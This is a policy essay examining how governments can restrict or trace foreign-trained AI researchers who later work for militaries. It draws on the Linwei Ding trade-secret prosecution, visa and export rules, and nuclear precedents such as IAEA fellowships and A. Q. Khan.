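Under American law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 covers theft of trade secrets abroad if the thief is an American citizen or permanent resident, or if any act that furthered the crime took place in the United States. A trainee who copies files in California and uses them in Shanghai meets the second condition.

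Civil courts can also award damages for conduct abroad. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld damages against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had hired engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia, who brought thousands of confidential documents with them. The court held that Motorola could claim damages for sales around the world because Hytera had promoted the resulting radios at American trade shows. But Hytera wanted to sell in America and had assets to lose, which may not be true of a military laboratory.

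The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is the closest AI example. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he came to America for a master's degree in 2010, worked for several technology companies and joined Google in 2019. He became a permanent resident in 2021. Starting in May 2022, he copied confidential files to a personal account, and the later indictment put the total at more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together.

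By then he was no longer a foreign trainee, and the deemed-export rule did not apply to him because he had a green card. He was still subject to trade-secret law, as a US-born engineer would have been. The case did not depend on anything he had learned during his master's degree.

Accounts differ on how much the former Google engineer took. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales de tecnología* (2026), drawing on Reuters, gives about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, a Bloomberg report, gives more than 2,000 pages of secrets. The figures may be compatible if 105 refers to documents rather than pages. Either way, most of what he took apparently did not count as a trade secret in the case, even though Google had kept it internal.

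While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document: "We have experience with Google's ten-thousand-card computational power platform." The document also proposed copying and improving the platform. Claiming the experience is not necessarily unlawful. An engineer may tell investors that he has worked on a huge cluster and may use his general understanding to build another, but he may not reproduce Google's confidential designs. Investors reading the pitch could not have known whether they were paying for general understanding or for those designs.

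Leaving the files behind would have made a case against him much harder to prove, but he could still have been liable, because American courts have often held that a person can misappropriate a secret by memorising it. A remembered table of settings from an unreleased model might well count, but the habit of checking the data loader first when the loss jumps would not. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge can restrict someone's new job only on evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, not merely because of what the person knows.

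A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Espionage is the more serious charge and requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out the seven espionage counts in August. He found too little evidence that Ding had such knowledge or intent when he copied the files, between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme only later in 2023.

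In September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Sentencing guidelines recommended at most six months. The Justice Department has appealed to restore the espionage counts, and Ding has appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Prosecutors had a record of the copying, a pitch that mentioned Google and a defendant, Ding, who was in California, but they have so far failed to prove that he meant to help the Chinese state. They would have no theft to charge against a returned trainee who took no files, whomever he meant to help. According to the indictment, Ding had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and the FBI searched his home shortly before. If he had already left, prosecutors might still have indicted him on the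 same evidence, but they probably could not have brought him to trial.

### Visas and sanctions

The United States can refuse a former trainee another visa, and courts rarely review a consular officer's decision. This gives people who want to attend conferences, visit relatives or work in America again a reason to stay away from military projects. The incentive is weak for someone who has settled into a good job at home. It works only if trainees know what would count against them and officials can find out what they did. Scientific meetings are also becoming easier to attend without an American visa. NeurIPS, for example, added a site in Mexico City in 2025, partly because many researchers had trouble getting into the United States.

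An American visa rule requires some visitors on J-1 exchange visas to spend a total of two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B work visa or a green card. The rule applies if their own government or the American government paid for the exchange, if their field is on a list of skills that their country needs, or if they came for medical training. Congress meant exchanges to benefit the visitor's country, so it wanted to keep poorer countries from losing the people they had sent.

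The two-year rule can prevent a Chinese scholar with a state scholarship from settling in America and taking a civilian job there, even though she is among the people officials are likely to worry about most. Waivers are available, but they often depend on the home government not objecting. The United States removed China and India from the skills list in December 2024, so the rule now affects far fewer of their AI researchers. The rule does not restrict anyone's work during the two years. A visitor can spend them in a military laboratory and then be eligible to apply for the work visa, unless another rule prevents it.

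Sanctions target the organisation that uses the skills. On 19 October 2026, the State Department imposed them on five Chinese companies connected with Ding, under an early 2023 law against trade-secret theft. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the targets were Zhisuan, a start-up programme called MiraclePlus, and three companies linked to it. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. The Straits Times reported that MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan and said it had received no warning. Beijing promised unspecified "necessary measures".

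That law requires a significant theft, so it would not help against an employer who merely hired a skilled graduate. BIS can add an organisation to the Entity List without any theft, if it considers the organisation's activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy. The organisation then has trouble buying American chips and software, which may well slow its AI work, but its staff keep their skills. Many Chinese military institutes are already on the list. Adding another for hiring one former trainee would add little, because it would already have lost most of its access to American suppliers.

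### Rules for a country's own people

States restrict their own nationals and former employees much more firmly than foreign trainees who have gone home. Those restrictions can cover the use of a skill even when no secret or controlled document is involved.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| American rule on Chinese chip-making, 2022 | Citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States | Supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence |
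| American law on former intelligence staff, 2022 | People who held sensitive intelligence posts | Security work for foreign governments for 30 months, and permanently for China and a few others |
| Australian law on military secrets, 2024 | Former defence staff and, for some training, any citizen or permanent resident | Working for or training a foreign military without permission, except for close allies |
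| Taiwanese travel rule, 2022 | People in state-funded core technologies, and for three years after they leave | Travelling to mainland China without approval |
| South Korean law on strategic industries, 2022 | Specialists whom chip-makers and similar companies designate | Joining a foreign competitor, if the specialist's contract forbids it |

American export rules usually control goods, software and technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in 2016 that they cover services only in a few cases. The oldest of these concern weapons of mass destruction. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Information*, the rules restrict what "United States persons" do to support such weapons "anywhere in the world". In October 2022, BIS applied the same approach to chips. An American engineer in Shanghai now needs a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced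 chips, even if every tool and document there comes from outside the United States.

Within days of the rule appearing, ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. The rule did not bind an employee with a Dutch passport. People can also change their citizenship. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, was an American citizen when the rule appeared and has since reportedly become a Chinese citizen again.

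This rule could apply to some former trainees. A Chinese student who stays in America, gets a green card and later takes a job at a Chinese chip factory is a "U.S. person" as long as she keeps her permanent residence, so the government can restrict her work there. A classmate who went home straight after graduation is not a U.S. person, so the rule doesn't cover her later work.

Rules on military staff address a problem similar to the one trainees pose. Former Western fighter pilots took well-paid jobs teaching Chinese pilots, some of them at a flying school in South Africa. They were paid mainly for judgement and habits gained over thousands of hours of flying. Australia responded with its 2024 law, which carries a prison sentence of up to 20 years. It had already arrested Daniel Duggan, a former US Marine pilot, at America's request. He denies the American charges of training Chinese pilots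 without a licence. The Australian government approved his extradition in December 2024.

The American restrictions on intelligence staff also followed a case in which former National Security Agency employees worked on hacking operations for the United Arab Emirates. In 2021, three former intelligence and military personnel agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle criminal charges, partly for providing defence services without a licence. As Americans, they needed permission to provide the service, so the government did not have to show that they had taken any files.

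Such limits are easier to justify than limits on foreign students. The state selected these people, often paid them, and told them secrets. They knew when they took the job that it came with obligations. Many also have pensions, houses and families in the country, so they have strong reasons to obey.

South Korean companies have even used the courts to stop chip specialists from joining companies in an allied country. In 2024 a Seoul court barred a former SK hynix researcher from working for the American company Micron until July of that year, with a penalty of ten million won for each day she disobeyed. The order lasted only a few months because her noncompete agreement was about to expire. She was also a Korean bound by a Korean contract and appearing before a Korean court, whereas an American university has no comparable legal power over a former fellow in Wuhan.

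China restricts its own AI specialists too, at least informally. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and had handed over their passports. No published law sets out these limits, so it is hard to know how many people they affect or what happens to those who ignore them. Someone who trained in the United States and then returns to China may also face them. The Chinese government can then decide whether that person travels and can ask them to work on military projects, while the host country has no comparable power over them.

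### A former fellow in a military laboratory

A Chinese researcher might spend a year as a visiting fellow in an open university group in Pittsburgh that trains neural networks to find flooded houses in aerial photographs and publishes its results. She might then go home, teach for two years, and join an army laboratory in Wuhan, where she trains a network to find armoured vehicles in drone footage.

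She uses a published model design, public code and the laboratory's own images. She also uses her experience from Pittsburgh, where she learned that a detector with excellent scores on sharp pictures can fail when objects are blurred or half hidden. She therefore builds a harder test before anyone relies on the system, and the army gets a better detector as a result.

She has not broken any American export rule, because the published design and code were never subject to one and her experience is not listed technology. The pre-2016 wording would not have changed this. Trade-secret law doesn't apply either, since she took nothing secret. If she had promised in her fellowship agreement to avoid military work, the university could end its relationship with her, but it almost certainly could not get a Chinese court to make her resign.

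American officials could refuse her next visa and add the laboratory to the Entity List, if it is not already there. If the laboratory depends on American chips, losing them could hurt the project, but it would hurt just as much if she had never left China.

The law can leave her former supervisor in Pittsburgh less free to discuss her work than she is to do it. If he knowingly advises her on the vehicle detector by video call, he may be providing a defence service to a foreign military. According to Berkeley Lab, defence services under the arms rules can include even informal instruction of foreign forces, in the United States or abroad. He would need a State Department licence, and American policy is to refuse such licences for China.

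The answer would change if she had also copied a sponsor's confidential sensor design in Pittsburgh and given it to the laboratory. She might then have stolen a trade secret and, if the design was export-controlled, exported it without a license. American prosecutors could charge her with both offenses, but they could not have her arrested until she visited the United States or a country willing to extradite her.

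## What did the nuclear field do about former trainees?

Governments have trained foreign nuclear scientists since the 1950s, knowing that some might go on to build weapons. Yet they made almost no systematic effort to track trainees who went home. They relied instead on controlling uranium, plutonium and the plants that produce them, and on promises from the trainees' governments.

### Atoms for Peace

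In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States declassified much reactor science, supplied research reactors and opened its laboratories to foreigners. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, started a school for foreign nuclear engineers in 1955. Historians usually say about 1,100 Indians trained at American nuclear facilities over the next two decades.

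India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water. India had promised both countries to use their help only for peaceful purposes, and it called the explosion peaceful. Its engineers had separated the plutonium by a chemical process that the United States had made public in the 1950s.

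It is harder to say how much the foreign training contributed. P. K. Iyengar, one of the project's leaders, had studied neutron scattering at Canada's Chalk River laboratory in the 1950s. But Raja Ramanna, who directed the project, had earned his doctorate in London before Atoms for Peace began, and Rajagopala Chidambaram, who helped design the device, had earned his in Bangalore. If North American laboratories had refused all Indian trainees from 1955, India would still have had some of the people it needed.

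After India's nuclear test, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on export limits. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and in 1978 Congress tightened the conditions on American nuclear exports. These measures dealt with reactors, fuel and technology, and none included a way to find out what the 1,100 trainees were doing.

### What an IAEA fellow promises

Eisenhower's proposal also led to the creation in 1957 of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. The agency awards fellowships for training abroad, normally for up to a year. According to the IAEA's *How to participate*, the fellowships are for graduates and technicians, mostly younger staff, and each is part of a project that the agency supports in the fellow's country. A fellow might learn to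 plan radiotherapy or to control insect pests with radiation.

Fellows are nominated by their own governments. On the IAEA's form, *Nomination for TC Fellowship / Scientific Visit*, applicants describe their recent work and the training they want, and officials explain how the country will use the training. The government also certifies that it knows of nothing in the applicant's character that should keep him or her out of nuclear installations, so the first character check comes from the same government that would run any secret weapons programme. The IAEA then decides whom to accept and can choose the host country, whose authorities must agree to take the fellow.

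The recipient state makes the broadest promise. *The Revised Guiding Principles and General Operating Rules* (IAEA, 1979) requires each government to sign an agreement before it receives help. The state must use the help only for peaceful purposes, which rules out nuclear weapons and "the furtherance of any military purpose". In November 2024, the IAEA listed 146 states with such agreements.

Fellows promise to return home and work for at least two years "in the field of peaceful uses of atomic energy", and their government certifies that it will offer them a suitable post. Like the American two-year rule for some exchange visitors, this mainly ensures that the home country benefits from the training. It does little for security, because it sends fellows back to the country whose weapons programme might recruit them. The form specifies no penalty for breaking the promise, and the fellow is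 free of it after two years, although the state remains bound by its own agreement.

Safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the IAEA uses to detect diversion, do not normally apply to fellowships. The 1979 rules make an exception if fellowships amount to a "substantial contribution" to a project in one of four sensitive areas: uranium enrichment, spent-fuel reprocessing, heavy-water production and plutonium handling. IAEA officials must then refer the matter to the agency's Board of Governors.

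### The 2009 audit

The most detailed public examination of these fellowships is *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. The auditors interviewed American and IAEA officials and analysed records from 1997 to 2007. They assessed whether American and IAEA procedures were adequate but did not try to trace individual fellows, so the audit cannot show whether any later worked on weapons. The IAEA also refused to give the auditors the results of its own proliferation reviews.

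The agency awarded about 1,600 fellowships a year. The United States hosted 1,022 fellows over the eleven years, or about 93 a year, roughly 6 per cent of the total. Even perfect American vetting would not have covered the roughly 94 per cent who went to other host countries.

Twenty-three of the 1,022 came from countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), such as Israel and Pakistan, or from countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism, such as Syria. Under the treaty, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because GAO counted people by country, and the subjects they studied included entomology and soil science as well as nuclear physics. Teaching a Pakistani to sterilise fruit flies adds little to Pakistan's weapons programme. The count could also miss an engineer from a treaty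 member who learned something much more useful for building weapons.

The State Department had no formal criteria for accepting fellows. When the auditors asked, it wrote down its informal guidelines, which excluded people from countries outside the NPT, although it had accepted fellows from Israel and Pakistan as recently as 2002. Staff at Argonne, who arranged the placements, believed the department excluded all state sponsors of terrorism, but the guidelines did not include that rule. Officials also said they would stop taking fellows from one Asian country because it was too rich, a criterion unrelated to weapons and also missing from the guidelines.

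The IAEA had no systematic way to learn whether former fellows were still in the same field, the same institute or even the same country. Its records of the training were also limited. In 2007 it approved 126 fellows and scientific visitors from Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, but the data it gave GAO did not show where they had studied.

The IAEA had tried once to contact former fellows. In 2005 it surveyed people who had held fellowships in 2001 and 2002, asking what they were doing and what they thought of the programme, and then questioned a sample from seven countries in more depth. Officials told GAO that they hoped to do more of this, mainly to help former fellows keep in touch and to improve the programme. The agency could therefore reach at least some fellows several years later, but a survey was a poor way to find weapons scientists, since someone who had joined a secret programme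 would be unlikely to report it.

American officials also reviewed the projects that fellowships were part of. An earlier audit, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety* (1997), recommended checking proposals from countries of concern before the IAEA approved them. Energy Department laboratories then reviewed 1,565 proposals between 1998 and 2006, but for 1,519 of them (97 per cent) they saw only the title.

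In 2006 Iran asked the IAEA for help with a project under the misleading title "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor". The project concerned a heavy-water reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium for weapons. IAEA staff supported the proposal, but the Board of Governors did not approve it after the United States and others objected.

The laboratories flagged 43 of the proposals as a possible risk or as needing more information, and the IAEA approved at least 34 of those 43. The approvals do not prove that the agency ignored real dangers, since a laboratory that had only a project's title might flag a harmless project. Apart from the Arak case, the State Department could not produce any record of what it had done about the laboratories' concerns. Officials said the records existed but they could not retrieve them.

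The State Department replied to the audit that nobody had shown that any IAEA project in a state sponsor of terrorism had contributed to weapons of mass destruction. GAO answered that a lack of evidence was not proof, given how little anyone knew about the projects. Both points are fair. Most of the programme was far from weapons work. In 2007, human health received 28 per cent of the money, and fuel-cycle and materials technology received about a third of one per cent.

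The department agreed that the IAEA should keep better track of former fellows, but the reasons it gave were to show the value of the projects and help plan new ones. It also warned that following all former trainees regularly would take more staff and money, since the agency trained more than 1,500 fellows and 2,000 course participants every year.

### Has tracking begun since?

The IAEA launched an online system called InTouch in early 2011 to stay in contact with fellows. Reporting this to Congress for GAO, Aloise (2011) noted in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* that the system's usefulness depended on fellows choosing to report where they were and what they were doing. GAO had not had time to verify the IAEA's progress independently.

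GAO later closed its recommendation on tracking as "implemented", while recording that the system was voluntary and that former fellows did not have to update their details. That label is generous, because IAEA had built a contact list it could use for follow-up but had no way to make fellows keep it current. The system's successor is mainly an administrative tool. IAEA's *Using InTouch+* describes it as a place for people to apply for training and for officials to approve them.

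According to the IAEA's guide for fellows (IAEA, 2022), fellows must send a training plan after four weeks if the fellowship lasts more than three months, and progress reports at intervals after that. A final report, giving the fellow's present position and duties, is due within a month of the end of training. The guide schedules no later reports, so the agency does not routinely check whether fellows keep their two-year promise. The nomination form obliges fellows to report changes that affect the terms of the award, but the agency again relies on them to do so.

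Other changes were easier to make. By 2011 the State Department had written formal criteria for fellows who wanted to study in the United States, which ruled out applicants from state sponsors of terrorism and from countries it considered gross violators of human rights. The IAEA also began sending out project descriptions five weeks before the decision instead of two, though an Energy Department official told GAO that the descriptions were not much more informative. American officials had tightened admission, which they controlled, but follow-up still depended on the fellows.

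There is no public evidence that the IAEA has since begun systematically tracking former trainees for security purposes. Intelligence agencies may well watch particular scientists, but that is different from tracking everyone who completes a fellowship.

### A. Q. Khan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who made Pakistan's uranium-enrichment programme work, is the best-known nuclear scientist to have trained abroad. He studied engineering in West Berlin and Delft and earned a doctorate in metallurgy from Leuven, in Belgium, in 1972. That year he joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He visited Urenco's plant at Almelo and translated German documents about its most advanced machines.

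Khan offered his help to Pakistan in 1974 and left the Netherlands for good at the end of 1975. He took centrifuge designs with him and a good knowledge of which European companies made the parts. Pakistan based its first centrifuges on Urenco's designs, and Khan later supplied the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Khan's university courses taught him metallurgy, which thousands of other students learned. His job gave him practical know-how and access to secrets. A firm rule on who could see the German documents would have protected those secrets without excluding Pakistanis from Delft, but it would not have kept him from learning how a centrifuge company worked or whom it bought from.

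Dutch officials had become suspicious of Khan before he left the Netherlands, and his employer moved him to less sensitive work in 1975. Ruud Lubbers, a former prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so it could watch him. If that is true, an intelligence service did monitor this one trainee, but that did not stop Pakistan from getting centrifuges.

In 1983 an Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence of attempted espionage and sentenced him to four years in prison. The case was based on letters he wrote from Pakistan asking a former colleague for confidential technical details. Prosecutors did not accuse him of using what he had lawfully learned. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because the authorities had not properly served him with the summons, and prosecutors never retried him.

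The Dutch had more success prosecuting Henk Slebos, a businessman who had known Khan since they were students in Delft and who sold equipment to Pakistan. A court convicted him in 1985 of exporting an oscilloscope without a licence. Slebos lived in the Netherlands, where investigators could reach him, and they could trace the oscilloscope because it had to be shipped out of the country.

### Does nuclear help lead to weapons?

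Khan's career shows how much damage one person can do, but not how often civilian help leads to weapons. Political scientists have compared countries to try to measure this. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received this help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building weapons, especially if they faced military threats. He argues that civilian help gives a country the trained people and technical base that make a bomb seem achievable.

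In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries receiving the IAEA's own assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which covers the production and processing of reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This finding bears more directly on fellowships, because they are part of the same assistance programme. But fuel-cycle assistance is a small, sensitive part of that programme, so the finding is weak evidence about a fellow in radiotherapy.

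Critics argued that causation may run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and fuel-cycle technology. Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig and others debated this with Fuhrmann in the journal *International Security* in 2010. Fuhrmann could point to India and South Africa, which received extensive civilian help before deciding to build weapons. Such cases weaken the objection but do not remove it, since leaders may want the option of a bomb long before they decide to build one.

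Researchers also disagree about which kind of help matters. In a separate study, Kroenig found that sensitive assistance, such as help with enrichment or bomb design, made a country more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, while ordinary civilian cooperation did not. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He argued that such programmes give a country more skill but also attract scrutiny and make it more vulnerable to sanctions. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so a few doubtful cases can change the results of any of these studies.

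None of the studies isolates the effect of training people. Jacques Hymans came closer in a 2011 study of Yugoslavia, whose government wanted the option of nuclear weapons after the Second World War. He argued that international cooperation weakened the Yugoslav programme, partly because it gave scientists foreign contacts and the chance to leave. One case cannot show that this happens generally, but the mechanism is plausible. The high share of Chinese AI graduates who stay in the country where they trained suggests that training abroad can drain talent from a rival in AI too. Together, these studies give good reason to worry about help with enrichment or reprocessing, but much weaker reason to restrict nuclear training in general.

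### Paying weapons scientists to do other work

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left thousands of weapons scientists with little or no pay. Western governments feared that Iran or North Korea would hire them. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. It began work in 1994, and a similar centre opened in Kyiv soon afterwards.

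Scientists proposed civilian projects, foreign governments chose which ones to fund, and the centre paid the participants directly. Participants had to record their time and report results to be paid, so funders had regular contact with the people they were worried about, and those people had a reason to keep responding. An IAEA fellow has no comparable reason to update an online profile. The Moscow centre supported tens of thousands of scientists over two decades.

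Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and those with Western grants were less willing to do so. This is only modest evidence that the grants worked, because the survey measured what people said they would do, and the scientists who won grants may already have had better prospects at home.

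The payments also covered only part of a scientist's time, so someone could study industrial lasers for the centre one day a week and work on Russian warheads on the others. Selecting the right people was also hard. In 2007 Congress's auditors reviewed projects in a related Energy Department programme and found that more than half of the scientists in them had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction.

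The Moscow centre also needed Russia's consent. Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw, and the centre later moved to Kazakhstan. A similar offer to AI researchers in China would need Beijing's permission and would have to compete with some of the best-paid jobs in the country. The Russian scientists were willing to take modest grants because many of their institutes could not pay them.

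### What nuclear inspectors can check

Nuclear controls could work despite poor follow-up of former trainees because a trained scientist cannot build a bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one weapon. These materials are hard to make, and inspectors can weigh them, seal their containers and compare the amounts with a country's declarations.

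| | Nuclear weapons | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Essential material | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Data and code, which people can copy, and chips with many other uses |
| Places to inspect | A small number of enrichment and reprocessing plants | Data centres, and for small models an ordinary office |
| Evidence of weapons work | Missing material, radioactive particles, an explosion | Training data, tests and final use, all easy to hide |
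| International duty | A treaty with inspections for nearly every country | No comparable treaty |

Inspectors can also find activity that a country has tried to hide. In 2003 they wiped surfaces at Iran's Natanz enrichment site and found particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said the particles came from second-hand centrifuge parts imported from abroad, and later analysis largely supported this by matching many of them to equipment from Pakistan. The inspectors could therefore trace some of Khan's technology from Pakistan to Iran without knowing which engineers had passed on the skills.

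The system has serious gaps. Three of the countries with nuclear weapons never joined the NPT, and North Korea left it. By GAO's count, 62 states and territories that received IAEA assistance had no additional protocol in force in 2007. An additional protocol gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared sites. But a government with a hundred well-trained nuclear engineers still has to build a plant that satellites or inspectors may find.

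AI's closest equivalent to such a plant is a very large data centre. Outsiders can often locate one from its buildings and power supply, and they could roughly estimate its computing capacity by counting its chips. But they could not tell from the chips whether the engineers were training a shopping assistant or a system for choosing targets.

Many military uses need far less computing power. The returned fellow in Wuhan could use a few chips to adapt a published model for her vehicle detector, so an inspector would have no scarce material to count.

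## Can a later military use be traced to earlier training?

The hypothetical fellow who went home from Pittsburgh to an army laboratory in Wuhan built a better vehicle detector because of something she learned abroad. To establish the same about a real fellow, an investigator would have to show that she trained abroad, that she later did military work, and that the training made a difference to what the army could do. Only the third step is attribution, which means showing that a particular training contributed to a particular later capability. Researchers are now fairly good at finding out where people trained. They find it much harder to learn who does military work, and they have hardly tried to measure the difference that training made.

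### How to measure a difference

Training made a difference if the military would otherwise have got the capability later or not at all. Analysts can express this difference as how much the training raised the chance of reaching the capability by a given date, or as how many months it saved.

Both measures depend on what would have happened instead. An applicant whom Britain refuses may train in Singapore or learn on the job in Wuhan. She may also leave the field, in which case the army will probably hire someone else. A host country should therefore compare admitting her with what would follow a refusal, which is often similar training elsewhere.

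Suppose a 200-person team is building a target-recognition system, and 30 of its members, or 15 per cent, trained abroad. Suppose also that if the host countries had refused all 30, the team could have found equally good replacements at home within three months. If nobody could make progress until the replacements arrived, the system would have been three months late. If the other 170 could have carried on without them, the delay might have been a week or two, or nothing.

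The 15 per cent share does not affect this calculation. If 100 people had trained abroad and the team could still replace them in three months, the delay would still be at most three months, even though the share would be 50 per cent. A single foreign-trained engineer would be only half a per cent of the team, but if she alone could do something essential, and nobody at home could learn it in less than a year, the project might lose that year without her.

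The training's measured contribution also depends on the date chosen. Suppose a team with 30 foreign-trained members is equally likely to finish at any time between months 18 and 30. It then has a 50 per cent chance of finishing by month 24. If the team would have taken three months longer without the training, the range would be months 21 to 33 and the chance would be 25 per cent, so the training contributed 25 percentage points. By month 36 the team would have finished either way, so the contribution is zero.

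Contributions measured by what a project would lose without each person don't add up to 100 per cent. If two engineers can each repair the training code, losing either one does the project no harm, but losing both may stop it. An investigator who looked at them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

### Finding out where people trained

The most direct method is to read people's CVs. Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek and AI Innovation*, did this for 31 researchers at DeepSeek, mostly the core contributors to its papers, and found where 22 of them had studied. Nearly all had taken their degrees in China. Two had foreign doctorates, from Monash University in Australia and the University of Texas, and another had visited Stanford as a student. The method is slow, and it misses people who post nothing about themselves, apparently including nine of the 31.

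A faster method is to collect the affiliations that authors print on their papers. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) took them from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications. DeepSeek's first five major papers had 223 authors, and OpenAlex had affiliations for 201 of them. Of these, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. The 2026 update covered more authors and found similar proportions.

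Some of the American affiliations, such as Boston Children's Hospital, a fuel-cell manufacturer and the infant charity Zero to Three, look wrong because they are unlikely places to learn to build language models. OpenAlex has probably merged different people with the same name. In *Significant errors in author information*, a 2026 discussion among OpenAlex users, one user listed authors with different names who shared a single identity number. Chinese names are especially easy to confuse when databases store them in Roman letters, because many different characters are then spelled alike.

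The errors probably affect some of the study's most striking examples. Zegart and Johnston credit Zhenda Xie with eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles and Optica, an optics society. Allen found that Xie was educated entirely in China and had interned at Microsoft's research lab in Asia. The American record probably belongs to an optical physicist. The study lists another DeepSeek author, Minghua Zhang, as having spent more than a decade at Stony Brook University, where a well-known climate scientist has the same name. It also lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although he took both his degrees at Zhejiang University and the usual accounts of his career include no American post.

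Merging two people's records makes a career look longer, more international and more productive. This would inflate both the number of authors with American experience and their citation counts, which may explain part of the finding that authors with American affiliations were the most accomplished group. The number of authors with American experience could also be too low, because the catalogue does not record an American master's degree if the student published nothing there.

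The finding that over half the authors had never left Chinese institutions is probably more reliable, because merged names would tend to make that group look too small. But the study is evidence only of where people trained and worked. DeepSeek is a commercial company, and Zegart and Johnston did not look for military projects. The Hoover Institution summary of the 2026 update describes the returnees as carrying home methods built in the American research system, but does not measure what those methods added. DeepSeek may well have been able to replace the returnees, since so many of their colleagues had learned the work in China.

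### Finding out who does military work

*Picking flowers, making honey* (Joske, 2018), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), gives the best-known count of Chinese military scientists abroad. It estimated that the Chinese military had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to foreign universities since 2007. About half were doctoral students, who could usually be found through their papers. The rest were visitors who stayed for up to a year, and few left any trace online.

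Joske's figure of more than 2,500 Chinese military scientists sent abroad is an estimate rather than a count of names. He began with a report in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that the National University of Defense Technology had sent 1,600 scientists abroad "in recent years". He took this to mean 2007 to 2013, or about 230 a year, which implied well over 2,000 by 2018. The university also accounted for about 80 per cent of the papers that Chinese military scientists wrote with foreigners. Joske assumed that it accounted for the same share of the scientists sent abroad, which brought the total to more than 2,500. If "recent years" meant ten years instead of seven, the total would be about 2,000. The estimate is reasonable as a rough size, but ASPI now states it as fact.

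The figures for individual countries are less reliable. British researchers appeared on about 21 per cent of the joint papers, so Joske assigned Britain 21 per cent of the scientists, or about 525. He acknowledged that a paper with authors from two foreign countries counts twice. The percentages also leave out visitors who published nothing, who may have gone to different countries.

Joske said a second set of public data supported his total, but he withheld it so that nobody in China would remove it. His caution makes sense, but other researchers cannot check that part of his work. Anyone who traces people through public records faces the same choice, because publishing the method may lead the other side to close the source.

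Some of the scientists had hidden where they worked. Joske identified two dozen new cases, at least 17 of them involving travel to Australia. Staff of the military's Information Engineering University, for example, claimed to come from the "Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute", which does not seem to exist but is listed as the affiliation on more than 1,300 publications. He exposed this partly by comparing two versions of an abstract and finding that the Chinese one gave the author's military university while the English one gave the institute. An automated search of English-language papers would have classed that author as a civilian.

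A court case in Norway involved a researcher with one of these false affiliations. Hu Xiaoxiang wrote five papers on hypersonic vehicles with his supervisor at the University of Agder, under a Norwegian grant for offshore wind energy. Norway expelled both men in January 2015, but a court overturned the expulsions that September. Hu's lawyer said there was no evidence that Hu was working with China on missiles. Joske later found Hu on the website of a missile research centre at the Chinese military's Rocket Force Engineering University. Hu had won a prize there in 2014 for a doctoral thesis on hypersonic aircraft and was a lecturer at the centre in 2016.

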